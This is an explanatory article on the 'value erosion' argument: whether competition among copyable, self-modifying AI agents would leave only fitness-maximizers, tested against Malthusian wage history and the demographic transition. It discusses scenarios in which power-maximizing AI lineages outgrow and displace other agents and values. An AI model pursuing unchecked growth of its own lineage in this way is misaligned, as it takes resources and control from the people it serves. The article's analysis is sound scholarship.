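# Will competition among self-modifying AI agents erode every value except fitness?

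## What is the argument that competition leaves only fitness?

Value erosion occurs when competition eliminates agents' values other than their own survival and growth, or reduces the share of resources devoted to those values. The idea appears mainly in writing on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI), though it originated in economics and evolutionary theory. People today spend much of their time and money on things that do little to increase their numbers or wealth, such as music, sport and looking after strangers. The worry is that agents with such habits would be outcompeted by agents that devote all their resources to growth. AI makes this worry more serious because software can copy itself within moments and an AI system may be able to redesign itself or its successors.

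Writers disagree about how likely this is. Some expect erosion unless someone prevents it. Others think an agent can keep its values and compete just as hard, or doubt that AI systems face this kind of selection at all.

### Fitness, selection and values

Fitness is the rate at which an agent or design leaves behind copies, successors or resources under its control. A program that copies itself twice a day is fitter than one that does so once a day, whatever their purposes. Calling something fit does not praise it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives the example of a germ that killed every mammal, which would have proved fitter than the mammals even though its victory would not be a good thing.

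Selection is change in a population that occurs because inherited differences affect how much each type propagates. It needs variation (members of the population differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents) and differential propagation (the differences affect who leaves more offspring). *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment that meets all three conditions. The experiment started with 20 AI agents, each an assistant for a service that answers arithmetic questions. Each agent received a slightly altered copy of the same written instructions. Agents differed only in their instructions, and parents passed on nothing else. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. If every new agent had instead received fresh random instructions, agents would still have gone bankrupt, but new agents would have inherited nothing from successful ones.

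Selection in such a process acts on lineages, where a lineage is an agent together with all its copies and successors. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives two present-day examples, the deployed instances of one model family and the successive versions of one agent configuration. In that paper's mathematical model, selection favours whatever behaviour makes the lineage grow fastest over the long run, which may differ from the behaviour that produces the most growth in any single generation.

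A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Someone who plays the piano alone at home for pleasure values music terminally, while someone who plays at weddings only for the fee values it instrumentally and will stop when the fees do. A pure fitness-maximizer is an agent that wants only to survive, grow and reproduce. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, calls such agents "locusts", though by the end of the talk he regretted the word because it implies a pest, and wondered whether "power maximizer" would be better. Bostrom calls the opposite type a eudaemonic agent, which keeps consciousness and interests it pursues for their own sake.

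Natural selection made humans, who are eudaemonic agents, so it can evidently produce terminal values other than fitness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) proposes that successful organisms evolved an internal mechanism that rules out bad moves beforehand, because an organism cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. This mechanism acts as a proxy for natural selection. Hunger and affection plausibly began as such proxies, yet the creature that feels them wants food and company rather than descendants. A proxy can also stop tracking fitness. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would do best to donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and that most people have no great desire of this kind.

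A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change its own design or goals, or design its successors. A simple example is a coding agent that rewrites its own standing instructions and then starts ten copies with the new text. Self-modification may cause value drift, an unintended change in the values of one agent or lineage. Displacement, in which one lineage crowds out the rest, can happen even if every lineage keeps exactly the values it began with.

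### The argument in six premises

Bostrom and later writers present the argument in prose, with varying emphasis. It rests on six premises.

1. Agents differ in how much they spend on things other than growth. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so high capability alone would not make agents alike. A small minority of pure growers is enough to start the process. Whether today's AI systems differ in the relevant way is part of the question of whether they are under this kind of selection now.

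2. That spending slows growth. Computing time that an agent devotes to music is time it does not devote to earning or copying. The premise fails for any value that pays its own way, so it depends on whether consciousness, play and friendship would survive because they are useful. It also fails if an agent can postpone its spending, which is the issue in whether an agent can keep its values and compete at full strength.

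3. Successors inherit the difference. If the copies of pure growers often turned into music lovers, growers could not build up their numbers. Exact copying makes inheritance more reliable in software than in animals, while redesign could make it less so. Hence the question of whether self-modification stops the erosion or speeds it up.

4. Resources are scarce. Where there is room for everyone, slow growers need not give anything up. The history of Malthusian wages shows what scarcity did to human incomes, and the same reasoning applies to whether AI agents that copy themselves would drive wages to subsistence.

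5. No authority restrains the competition. A tax or a ban could change which agents grow fastest. Bostrom thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could do this reliably, which raises the question of what could stop the process and at what cost.

6. The process runs long enough. Most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and either selection has not yet caught up with modern conditions or something is wrong with the argument. That is the dispute over whether the demographic transition, the historical fall from high death and birth rates to low ones, refutes it.

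If all six hold, agents that spend on nothing but growth end up with nearly all resources.

The argument depends most on premise 2, which has to hold separately for each value that competition is supposed to remove. Showing that a value is a disadvantage in ordinary times is not enough. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models an AI lineage that serves humans and copies itself more slowly as a result. When a shock strikes, humans help to restore the instances that served them. Selection in the model works on average logarithmic growth, which rare disasters reduce sharply, so the lineage can do better in the long run despite its slower copying. This happens when the extra protection outweighs the advantages AI instances would have had without serving anyone. Premise 2 therefore needs its own argument, though the result depends on humans still being able to restore some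 AI systems and not others, and offers no reassurance about a world in which they have lost that power.

Premise 3, by contrast, may be stronger than the conclusion requires. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, described two routes in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. When one group has an advantage, pressure from that group eventually forces the others to adopt it, or they lose their resources to the fitter group. On the first route, the same agents remain but give up their values. Bostrom adds that foresight could make this happen sooner, because powers that expect to lose may cut back on whatever they enjoy long before any rival overtakes them.

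Even if the argument were sound, it would support less than people often conclude from it. Its six premises support the claim that competition removes agents with values other than fitness. That differs from the claim that competition drives incomes down to a bare minimum, since poor agents may still love music. To conclude that everything worth valuing disappears, one must also show that pure growers have no worthwhile features, which Carlsmith treats as an open question. Pure growers would have to be highly intelligent and build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with any sufficiently sophisticated, self-reflective mind, a world of them would contain plenty of it.

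### How fast the odds would shift

The speed of the process follows from a short calculation. Suppose pure growers reinvest all their income, so that their holdings G grow at rate r. The other agents, the spenders, earn the same return on their holdings S but devote a share s of their income to things they value for their own sake. Their holdings grow at rate (1 − s)r. After time t:

G(t) = G(0) × exp(r t)

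S(t) = S(0) × exp((1 − s) r t)

Dividing the second line by the first gives the odds in favour of the spenders:

S(t) / G(t) = [S(0) / G(0)] × exp(−s r t)

The growth that both groups have in common cancels out. Only the difference between them, s times r, remains.

If the spenders start with 99% of all resources and spend just 1% of their income on other things, their odds start at 99 to 1 and reach 1 to 99 when they hold 1% of resources. The odds have then fallen by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so the shift takes 9.19 / (s r). With growth of 5% a year, this is 9.19 / 0.0005, or about 18,400 years. If resources double every month, r is about 8.3 per year and the shift takes about 110 years. Bostrom thinks a population of copyable minds could double in days or less, which would shorten the time further.

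| Growth of resources | Time if spenders spend 1% | Time if spenders spend 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 18,400 years | 1,840 years |
| Doubling every year | 1,330 years | 133 years |
| Doubling every month | 110 years | 11 years |
| Doubling every day | 3.6 years | 4.4 months |

At s = 1%, the spenders' share takes about 1,326 doublings to fall from 99% to 1%, however long each doubling takes. That many doublings would multiply the initial stock of resources by roughly 10^399, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Bostrom points out that even settling space in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only as a power of time, far more slowly than exponential growth. Growth alone therefore cannot produce this shift when the spenders differ so little from their rivals.

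Once expansion slows, the shift has to come from turnover. Suppose the total stays constant, a fraction d of everyone's holdings wears out each year, and agents compete to replace it. When s is small, the gap between the two groups' growth rates is about s times d, so d replaces r in the formula. If 5% of holdings turn over each year, the shift again takes about 18,400 years. If nothing wears out, changes hands or dies, the shares stay fixed. Durable agents with secure property could therefore keep their share for a very long time, even against more efficient rivals.

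The formula also assumes that s never changes. Spenders who cut back as soon as they noticed their share falling would slow the process, but they would give up some of what they wanted the resources for.

### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom distinguishes two things that could happen to eudaemonic agents. They might gradually lose all their resources to fitness-maximizers and die out, as commonly happens when one organism outcompetes another. Or they might survive forever, perhaps as numerous as before, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling.

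While total wealth is growing, the formula describes only a decline in the spenders' share of it. At 5% growth and 1% spending, their holdings still increase by 4.95% a year, and they are far richer when they own 1% of the world than when they owned 99%. Extinction requires something more, such as theft, war or a fixed total in which one group's gain is another's loss. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could fend off expropriation forever, but he does not try to prove that they couldn't.

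Bostrom also regards a shrinking share for eudaemonic agents as a disaster, because of what they could otherwise have done with the resources. Strict property rights might protect what they already own, but unclaimed territory would still go to the fitness-maximizers, who by assumption get there first. Yet he allows that agents without eudaemonic values could do good on balance by enlarging the total, and gives the example of robots that own property and feel nothing. Both points can be right about different resources. A factory built by a fitness-maximizer adds to what exists, whereas a distant star was there already and could have served someone else. The harm from a falling share therefore depends largely on how much of the future's wealth is newly produced rather than claimed from what already existed.

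### From Malthus to "value erosion"

The oldest part of the argument concerns income. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, traces the "Malthusian trap" to Thomas Robert Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* of 1798. Malthus held that higher wages would let workers raise more surviving children, whose labour would push wages back down. He was less gloomy in the second edition than his reputation suggests, and Bostrom quotes his view that prospects for easing the evils he described were "far from being entirely disheartening".

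In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson examined the economics of uploads, which are computer emulations of scanned human brains. In 1998 he examined which strategies would win a race to colonise space. The argument now concerned a population that could copy itself at will, and it covered what kind of agents there would be as well as how many.

Bostrom circulated a draft of his paper in May 2001 and published it in 2004, thanking Hanson for comments. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading to good things because it has so far. He described two scenarios, one in which minds outsource so many functions that nobody conscious remains, and one of endless drudgery. He presented them only as possibilities, writing, "This paper will not claim that this is what will happen." He saw no strong reason to think that evolution would or would not take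 such a course by default. Later writers have sometimes gone further and treated the scenarios as the expected outcome.

Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, drew an analogy to Spiegelman's monster, a stripped-down strand of RNA (a molecule that carries genetic information) that outcompeted the longer original it came from. Sotala worried that technology would loosen the constraints on human bodies and minds in a similar way, and so tempt people to discard whatever had become unnecessary. If some people refused, others would do it and might end up ruling the world.

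The most widely read version of the argument is Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander imagines rats that arrive on an empty island, where they live well and make art until they multiply and food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, loses fewer of its members in each generation, and eventually replaces the artists. He finds the same structure in sweatshops, arms races and cancer, and calls such cases multipolar traps. Wherever competitors can give up some value to gain an advantage, he argues, those who do so prosper and the rest disappear. He thinks spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have held the traps in check so far. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination will be enough.

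Carlsmith objects that the essay does not adequately separate two problems. One is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and would be better off with an agreement they could trust. The other, harder problem is competition from pure fitness-maximizers. A locust that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster does not want to stop, so there is no bargain to offer it. Alexander's rats could illustrate either problem, depending on whether the sect that gave up art misses it. The six premises concern the harder problem, since they require only that the types differ and that one grows faster.

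The name "value erosion" is more recent. EA Forum's *Value erosion* lists a July 2019 document by Dafoe under that title. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) starts with a race to build advanced AI in which developers cut corners on safety. He then argues more generally that, under intense competition, a trade-off between any human value and performance gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice the value. His possible present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. In the long run, he writes, competition could favour countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. He credits Bostrom, Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had written of "greedy patterns". Dafoe's concept is broader than the argument in six premises because it includes values that erode without anyone being replaced, as when a company gives up its customers' privacy to keep pace with a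 rival.

A common objection is that centuries of technical progress and military and economic rivalry have, on the whole, left people better off. Dafoe (2022), in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, replies that life did not obviously improve after earlier revolutions such as the adoption of farming. The gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more productive and states needed educated, willing citizens. If AI replaces more labour than it assists, and governments come to need their citizens less, those gains could stop or reverse. This is a reason past progress might not continue, but it does not show that competition was working against human welfare all along.

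## What does the history of Malthusian wages show?

Farming techniques improved for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, but historians dispute whether ordinary people grew richer as a result. Malthus's theory implies that they did not. The centuries before 1800 offer evidence on two claims in the argument about value erosion, that competition for scarce resources drives incomes down and that people on low incomes give up everything that does not help them survive and have children.

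### How the model works

The Malthusian model assumes that population grows faster when people are better off, because couples marry earlier and have more children, and fewer people die of the epidemics that tend to follow bad harvests. It also assumes that the supply of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

Suppose someone invents a better plough. Output per worker rises, families raise more surviving children, and a generation later more people work the same land. Output per worker then falls until each adult raises, on average, just one child who reaches adulthood. In this state, called a Malthusian equilibrium, income per head is just enough to keep the population constant. The population is larger than it was before the plough, but people are no richer.

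Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, express the model in two equations:

y = (A × X / L)^α

n = γ × y / ρ

In the first equation, y is income per worker, A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how steeply income falls as more workers share the land. In the second equation, n is the number of surviving children per adult (the model gives each child one parent), γ is the share of income that adults choose to spend on children, and ρ is the cost of raising a child. Population stays constant when n equals 1, so equilibrium income is ρ / γ. Technology and land do not appear in that expression, so they affect only the equilibrium population.

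In an example district, A × X is 100,000 and α is one half. Raising a child takes 2.5 sacks of grain, and adults spend a quarter of their income on children. Equilibrium income is 2.5 / 0.25, or 10 sacks, and the land supports 1,000 workers at that income. The table shows what happens after each of two separate events, a technique that doubles A and a plague that kills half the workers.

| | Workers after better technique | Income (sacks) | Workers after plague | Income (sacks) |
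|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| At once | 1,000 | 14.1 | 500 | 14.1 |
| 1 generation later | 1,414 | 11.9 | 707 | 11.9 |
| 2 generations later | 1,682 | 10.9 | 841 | 10.9 |
| 4 generations later | 1,915 | 10.2 | 958 | 10.2 |
| In the long run | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

Income jumps by 41% in both cases and then gradually returns to 10 sacks. The new technique doubles the population in the long run, while the plague has no lasting effect on population or income.

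### English wages and the Black Death

The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, was the nearest thing to an experiment of this kind. Clark (2007), in *The long march of history*, favours an estimate of nearly 6 million people in England around 1300. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that repeated plagues then halved the population by 1450. The real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) of unskilled building workers paid by the day rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. The pattern matches the plague columns of the table, except that the return took far longer than four generations.

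An earlier study, *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005), found no trend in builders' wages between 1209 and 1800, as the Malthusian model predicts. But calculating annual income from a daily wage requires knowing how many days people worked. Many historians, including Robert Allen, assumed 250 days a year in every century.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided that assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year. These men usually received board and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf valued the board and lodging at the cost of Allen's "respectability basket", a year's supply of bread, meat, beer, clothing, fuel and other goods for one adult, with 2,500 calories a day. They then calculated how many baskets a man's total pay could buy.

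| Decade | Baskets a year, men hired by the year | Baskets a year, day wages for 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1300s | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| 1340s | 1.21 | 2.11 |
| 1360s | 1.21 | 2.72 |
| 1400s | 1.73 | 3.86 |
| 1450s | 2.04 | 3.97 |
| 1590s | 1.34 | 2.08 |
| 1690s | 1.93 | 1.86 |
| 1790s | 2.52 | 2.24 |
| 1840s | 3.83 | 2.71 |

Both columns rise after the plague and fall as the population recovers. But in the annual series, pay stayed flat for about twenty years after the plague arrived and peaked at about half the level implied by day wages. It rose with few interruptions from about 1600, which a strictly Malthusian account does not predict.

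The method probably understates the swings in pay. It counts each man's board as exactly one basket, whatever his employer served, so only his cash pay can vary. When Humphries and Weisdorf let the quality of the board rise and fall with cash pay, they found deeper declines in hard times and stronger recoveries.

If men hired by the day and by the year earned similar annual incomes, dividing annual pay by daily pay gives the length of the working year. This calculation gives under 150 days in the Middle Ages and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Clark and McComb (2021), in *Before the Dawn*, reject such a short medieval year. Employers sometimes fed day labourers and paid them less cash, and the difference in pay shows what a day's food cost. A carpenter who earned 4 pence without food or 2.5 pence with it was in effect spending 38% of his wage on the day's food. A man who worked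 100 days a year had to live for 3.65 days on each day's pay, so his daily food could have cost at most 27% of it. Yet food's average share of the day wage between 1350 and 1602 was 41%, almost the same as the 40% of 1834, when labourers worked at least 300 days a year.

This test assumes that men ate as well at home as they did at an employer's table, which may not have been true. Clark and McComb also have evidence that does not depend on that assumption. For example, skeletons show that the English of 1200 to 1500 were as tall as those of 1800, which would be surprising if they had been much poorer.

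Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018) disagree with Clark in *Clark's Malthus delusion*. They estimated incomes from what the economy produced instead of from wages, and found that England slowly grew richer. Clark and McComb put the growth in those estimates at 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1801. On Clark's side, Clark, Cummins and Smith (2012), in *Malthus, Wages, and Preindustrial Growth*, used occupations recorded in probate documents to estimate that only 60% of English workers farmed in both 1560–79 and 1653–60. A very poor country would normally need a larger share of its people to grow food, so this favours the higher estimates of early incomes.

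The dispute is mainly about how poor medieval workers were and whether their incomes had a slight upward trend. Growth of 0.2% a year adds only about 10% in fifty years, so even Clark's opponents describe growth much slower than modern growth. Neither side denies that wages rose when plague made workers scarce and fell when their numbers recovered.

### Technology without higher incomes

England's wages might have followed population for local reasons, so Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If the Malthusian model is right, places with better land or techniques should have had more people per square kilometre but similar incomes.

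They measured land productivity from the share of arable land and from soil and temperature data. Technology was harder to measure, because a dense population may itself produce more inventions. As a substitute they used the number of years since each country's people took up farming, reasoning that early farmers gained a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. To check that early farming caused the higher density, they used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication that lived in each region in prehistoric times. With this check, the estimated effect of early farming on population density in 1500 became larger.

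Income figures for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. Among them, land that was 1% more productive went with 0.58% higher population density and 0.04% higher income, and the income difference was not distinguishable from zero. A 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% higher density and 0.16% higher income. That income difference was not distinguishable from zero either, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.4%. The income figures are reconstructions by the economist Angus Maddison, and testing Malthus with them would be circular if Maddison had filled gaps by assuming that Malthus was right. Maddison denied doing so, and Ashraf and Galor's results changed little when they gave more weight to the countries with more frequent data. Overall, the study supports the model's long-run prediction, more firmly for land than for technology.

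### How strong and how fast the pressure was

A long-run tendency may still be too weak to matter much in any particular century. To measure its strength, Bouscasse and colleagues first had to separate the effect of population on wages from the effect of productivity. At a given level of productivity, more workers mean lower wages, and the data from 1300 to 1630 fit a single downward-sloping curve of wages against population. Higher productivity would shift the whole curve up, so the same number of people would earn more.

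They estimated the slope of the curve from the Black Death. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, they found that each 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They then used the slope to calculate how far the curve had shifted in each decade. Productivity growth was zero until about 1600, then about 2% a decade until 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

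Population responded only weakly to income. A doubling of real income raised population growth by about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, England would have needed 354 years to regain half the people it lost, or 116 years if the working year varied as Humphries and Weisdorf think, whereas in the example above most of the rise in income disappears within one generation. The estimate behind the 354 years is too uncertain to rule out that population did not respond to income at all. Part of the delay must come from the time children take to grow up, which copyable AI workers would not need.

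When the response is this slow, steady technical progress can keep wages well above their old level. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, the equilibrium wage w satisfies

log w = g / (a × b) + constant

where g is productivity growth per decade, a measures the importance of land in production, and b is the response of population growth to income. With their estimates of 0.49 for a and 0.09 for b, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles the wage, and 6% roughly quadruples it. A high level of technology makes no difference in the long run, as in Ashraf and Galor's model, but technology that keeps improving does. This would help to explain the golden ages of Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic, which critics have cited against Malthus. Once productivity stopped growing, wages would have taken centuries to fall back.

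Incomes could also differ between regions for long periods. Allen's work on day wages suggested that England and the Low Countries pulled ahead of the rest of Europe between 1500 and 1750. Humphries and Weisdorf think that comparison needs revision, since the number of days worked may have changed differently across regions. But a lasting gap would not by itself contradict the model, because equilibrium income depends on how people live as well as on how fast their techniques improve.

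### Low incomes and other values

In Ashraf and Galor's model, equilibrium income is the cost of a child divided by the share of income that adults spend on children. If the people in the earlier example spent a fifth of their income on children instead of a quarter, their equilibrium income would rise from 10 sacks to 12.5, and the same land would support 640 workers instead of 1,000. They would live better indefinitely, without any improvement in technique.

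Any custom that reduces births at a given income keeps wages up. Women in north-western Europe, for example, commonly married in their mid-twenties, years after they could first have had children. Higher mortality also limits population, so dirt and violence may have kept wages up too. Bouscasse and colleagues list hygiene, marriage, contraception and violence among the factors that determine the wage when productivity is not growing. A Malthusian wage is therefore the income at which a population with particular customs and diseases stops growing, and it can be well above what people need to survive.

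English diets fit this description. Clark and McComb counted food sellers in medieval towns to find out what people ate. Lincoln had 14 bakers and 17 sellers of meat, fish or dairy between 1289 and 1319. Between 1320 and 1349 it had 12 bakers and 26 of these other sellers. Day wages were then at their lowest point between 1209 and 1869, yet townspeople still bought a good deal of food that cost more per calorie than bread. They had not cut their spending to the biological minimum, though people in the countryside may have eaten less well.

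They had not given up everything else, either. Masons built the central tower of Lincoln Cathedral around 1310, when an unskilled man's annual pay was close to its lowest. Poor labourers did not have to pay for it all, because landowners in a Malthusian economy collect high rents when land is scarce, even though wages are low. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that workers received between 60% and 80% of English income from 1260 to 1850. The rest went to landowners and other owners of property, including the Church.

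Labourers themselves may have chosen leisure over more income. Humphries and Weisdorf cite historians who think that medieval workers aimed for a certain amount of money or goods and stopped work when they had it. If so, many responded to the high wages after the plague by working less, when they could have earned more and supported larger families. But they may instead have been unable to find more work, and Clark and McComb's evidence indicates that the working year was not short in the first place. Leisure is therefore weaker evidence than cathedrals that people near a Malthusian equilibrium kept values other than fitness, although holy days and festivals certainly took up some of their time.

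The Malthusian mechanism gives no reason to expect such things to disappear, because it reduces income per head without determining how people spend it. It may not even hold down every kind of income. Lemin Wu, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Subsistence economies and surplus economies* (2013), points out that a dollar's worth of diamonds does less for survival and reproduction than a dollar's worth of grain. Cheaper grain leads to more births, which cancel the gain, but cheaper diamonds have little effect on births, so people can go on enjoying them.

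Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, concludes that living standards should have risen whenever techniques for making luxuries improved faster than techniques for producing necessities. To explain why they apparently stagnated, Wu proposes that selection among groups acted through migration that ran more in one direction than the other, and proves that even a slight bias in migration can suppress a strong tendency to grow. If this happened, past poverty was partly due to selection against luxury, which is much closer to value erosion than anything in Malthus. But the proof shows only that this process could have worked, and other explanations are possible. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, so there may have been little growth for migration to suppress.

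Selection could also act among families. In the earlier example, some families might spend a quarter of their income on children and others a fifth, with their children doing the same. At any given income, the first group would raise 25% more surviving children. Starting from 1% of the population, it would reach 99% after about 41 generations, or a little over a thousand years. As it spread, income would fall towards 10 sacks, where the other families would raise only 0.8 surviving children per adult and so shrink by a fifth each generation. In this case low income and the loss of other values do go together, but only because families differ and children inherit the difference.

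The calculation also assumes that both kinds of family always have the same income. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, 2022) shows that the result can depend on this assumption. In its model, two groups of hunter-gatherers compete for land, and the larger group occupies more of it. If a group that is ten times as large holds ten times the land, the group with the stronger preference for children can drive the other to extinction. If the larger group holds less than ten times the land, the smaller group has more land per person, and both survive. Families that kept their land while having few children may have had similar protection.

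People who expect values to erode can reply that art and religion survived because selection had too little time to remove them. The plausibility of this reply depends on how much family sizes differed. If the more fertile families had only 1% more surviving children, they would need about 920 generations, or at least 23,000 years, to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. Farming is only about 10,000 years old. Imperfect inheritance would slow the process further, and many practices also spread outside the family. Monasteries, for example, lasted for centuries by recruiting from other people's families, although their members were supposed to have no children. But if some families really did have 25% more children because of inherited values, the farming era was long enough for them to take over several times.

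Another reply is that some of these practices helped people survive. A shared religion might have made neighbours more willing to help each other after a bad harvest, and festivals might have helped young people find partners. *Human Brain Evolution in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, 2023) models how a large brain, which uses a lot of energy, can still spread through the population if the advantage it gives in thinking outweighs that drawback. Religion may have lasted for the same reason, in which case it was safe only while its advantages outweighed its burdens.

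## Does the demographic transition refute the argument?

In the demographic transition, death and birth rates fell as countries grew rich. This seems to count against the argument for value erosion, because people richer than any of their ancestors have spent their wealth on education, travel, comfort and much else besides children. How strongly it counts depends on why birth rates fell and whether they are likely to stay low.

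### How far birth rates have fallen

Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life if current birth rates at each age continued. In a rich country, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population constant in the long run. The American Academy of Actuaries' *On Fertility* puts the worldwide figure closer to 2.3, because death rates are higher in poor countries.

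The world fertility rate was about 5.3 in 1963, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024. More than half of all countries are now below the replacement level of 2.1, and IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the UN expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fertility may be falling faster than the UN forecast. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude in an August 2026 paper, described in the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, that the world probably dropped below replacement level in 2026.

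In some countries, fertility fell within a single generation. Thailand went from more than six births per woman in the early 1960s to fewer than two by the early 1990s, as Prospect's *Too few people?* notes. *Downside of Fertility*, by the economist Claudia Goldin, dates below-replacement birth rates in the United States and Europe to the mid-1970s. *Replacement Fertility* (2024) gives fertility rates of 1.16 for Spain in 2022, and for South Korea 0.92 in 2019 and 0.72 in 2023. Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, and its government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year.

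Part of these declines may be due to women having children later, which temporarily lowers the total fertility rate even if they end up with as many children as their mothers had. But delay cannot explain most of a fall from six births per woman to two.

### Why people had fewer children

In the Malthusian model, adults who become richer raise more surviving children. Fertility can fall as income rises only if people spend a smaller share of their income on children or if each child costs more. The main theories of the transition explain why one or the other happened.

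The economist Gary Becker argued that parents trade off how many children they have against how much they spend on each. If a couple spend $200,000 on each child rather than $50,000, another child will cost them $200,000 rather than $50,000, unless they treat that child worse than the others. So anything that makes education more worthwhile also makes large families more expensive. Oded Galor and others have argued that industrial technology did this by raising the demand for educated workers.

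Comparisons between countries fit this account. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) confirms that countries with more education, higher incomes and lower death rates tend to have lower fertility. But over the past 60 years, the countries where these measures improved most were only slightly more likely to have the largest falls in fertility. The paper attributes much of the remaining variation to marriage and inheritance customs and to the spread of cultural norms.

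If a few well-educated children eventually produced more descendants than many poorly educated ones, small families would maximize fitness, and the transition would be no puzzle for evolutionary theory. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this idea in Sweden. Descendants of small families did better socially and economically, but there were fewer of them. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviewed the wider literature and found no evidence that low-fertility families ever turn their economic advantage into a reproductive one.

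Another cause is that fewer children die. Where one child in three dies young, a couple needs three births to expect two survivors, but where almost none die, two births are enough. Aitken (2024), in *Population decline*, counts this among the reasons couples now choose small families. Lower child mortality can explain a fall to about two births per woman but not a fall to one, because at that point couples are also raising fewer surviving children.

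Contraception made small families easier to achieve, although people also had to want them. N-IUSSP's *Fertility transitions in the Global South* attributes fertility declines in poorer countries to a preference for smaller families and a greater ability to act on it. Colleran points out that withdrawal, which requires no modern technology, was important in many countries' declines. In sub-Saharan Africa, people who use contraception often have more children than people who don't, perhaps because many use it to space out births rather than to stop having children.

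Of the explanations for the fertility decline, the spread of norms bears most directly on value erosion. The Princeton European Fertility Project, which mapped the decline in Europe province by province, found that it began at very different levels of economic development and often followed linguistic and cultural boundaries. More recently, Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg traced the decline outwards from France and found that it reached societies culturally closer to France earlier.

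Colleran describes several models of how such a norm could spread even though the people who adopt it have fewer children. Someone who postpones having children to become a teacher may influence hundreds of other people's children. People also tend to imitate those with high status, and people who put their careers first are more likely to win high-status positions. In one model, a preference for small families spreads through a population even under strong natural selection for large ones, as long as people learn enough from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm.

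### The case that it refutes the argument

If competition quickly removed values other than reproduction, we should see the effect in the societies that have competed most successfully. But the United States and Europe have had birth rates below replacement for about fifty years and are still among the richest and most powerful places in the world. High-fertility groups within them have not taken over. Poorer countries have mostly moved towards the habits of rich ones, though someone who considered only offspring might have expected the reverse.

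This may be because people acquire values from friends, teachers and strangers as well as from their parents. The argument in six premises treats values as passing only down a lineage, so that the values of people with few descendants die out. But the idea of having one child and a career can gain adherents much faster than the children of large families can grow up, so many people can come to hold it even though its holders leave few descendants.

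Having many descendants is also different from controlling many resources, though "fitness" in the argument can mean either. A family with a single heir in each generation may own as much after a century as a family with hundreds of members, and Goodman and colleagues' results suggest that small families gain something in wealth and status. A group's share of the population can therefore grow without its share of wealth growing, and competition would erode values only if its share of wealth grew.

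These points show that selection among human families has been weak compared with cultural change over the past two centuries, but not that it will remain so. The argument's last premise is that competition runs long enough, and two centuries is only about seven human generations.

### The disequilibrium reply

Bostrom replies that humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Evolution gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to the children they already had, and before modern contraception these were enough to produce large families. The environment then changed faster than human desires could evolve. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are now, people would eventually evolve a direct desire for many descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural evolution might raise birth rates sooner, through the spread of a creed that favoured large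 families and forbade contraception.

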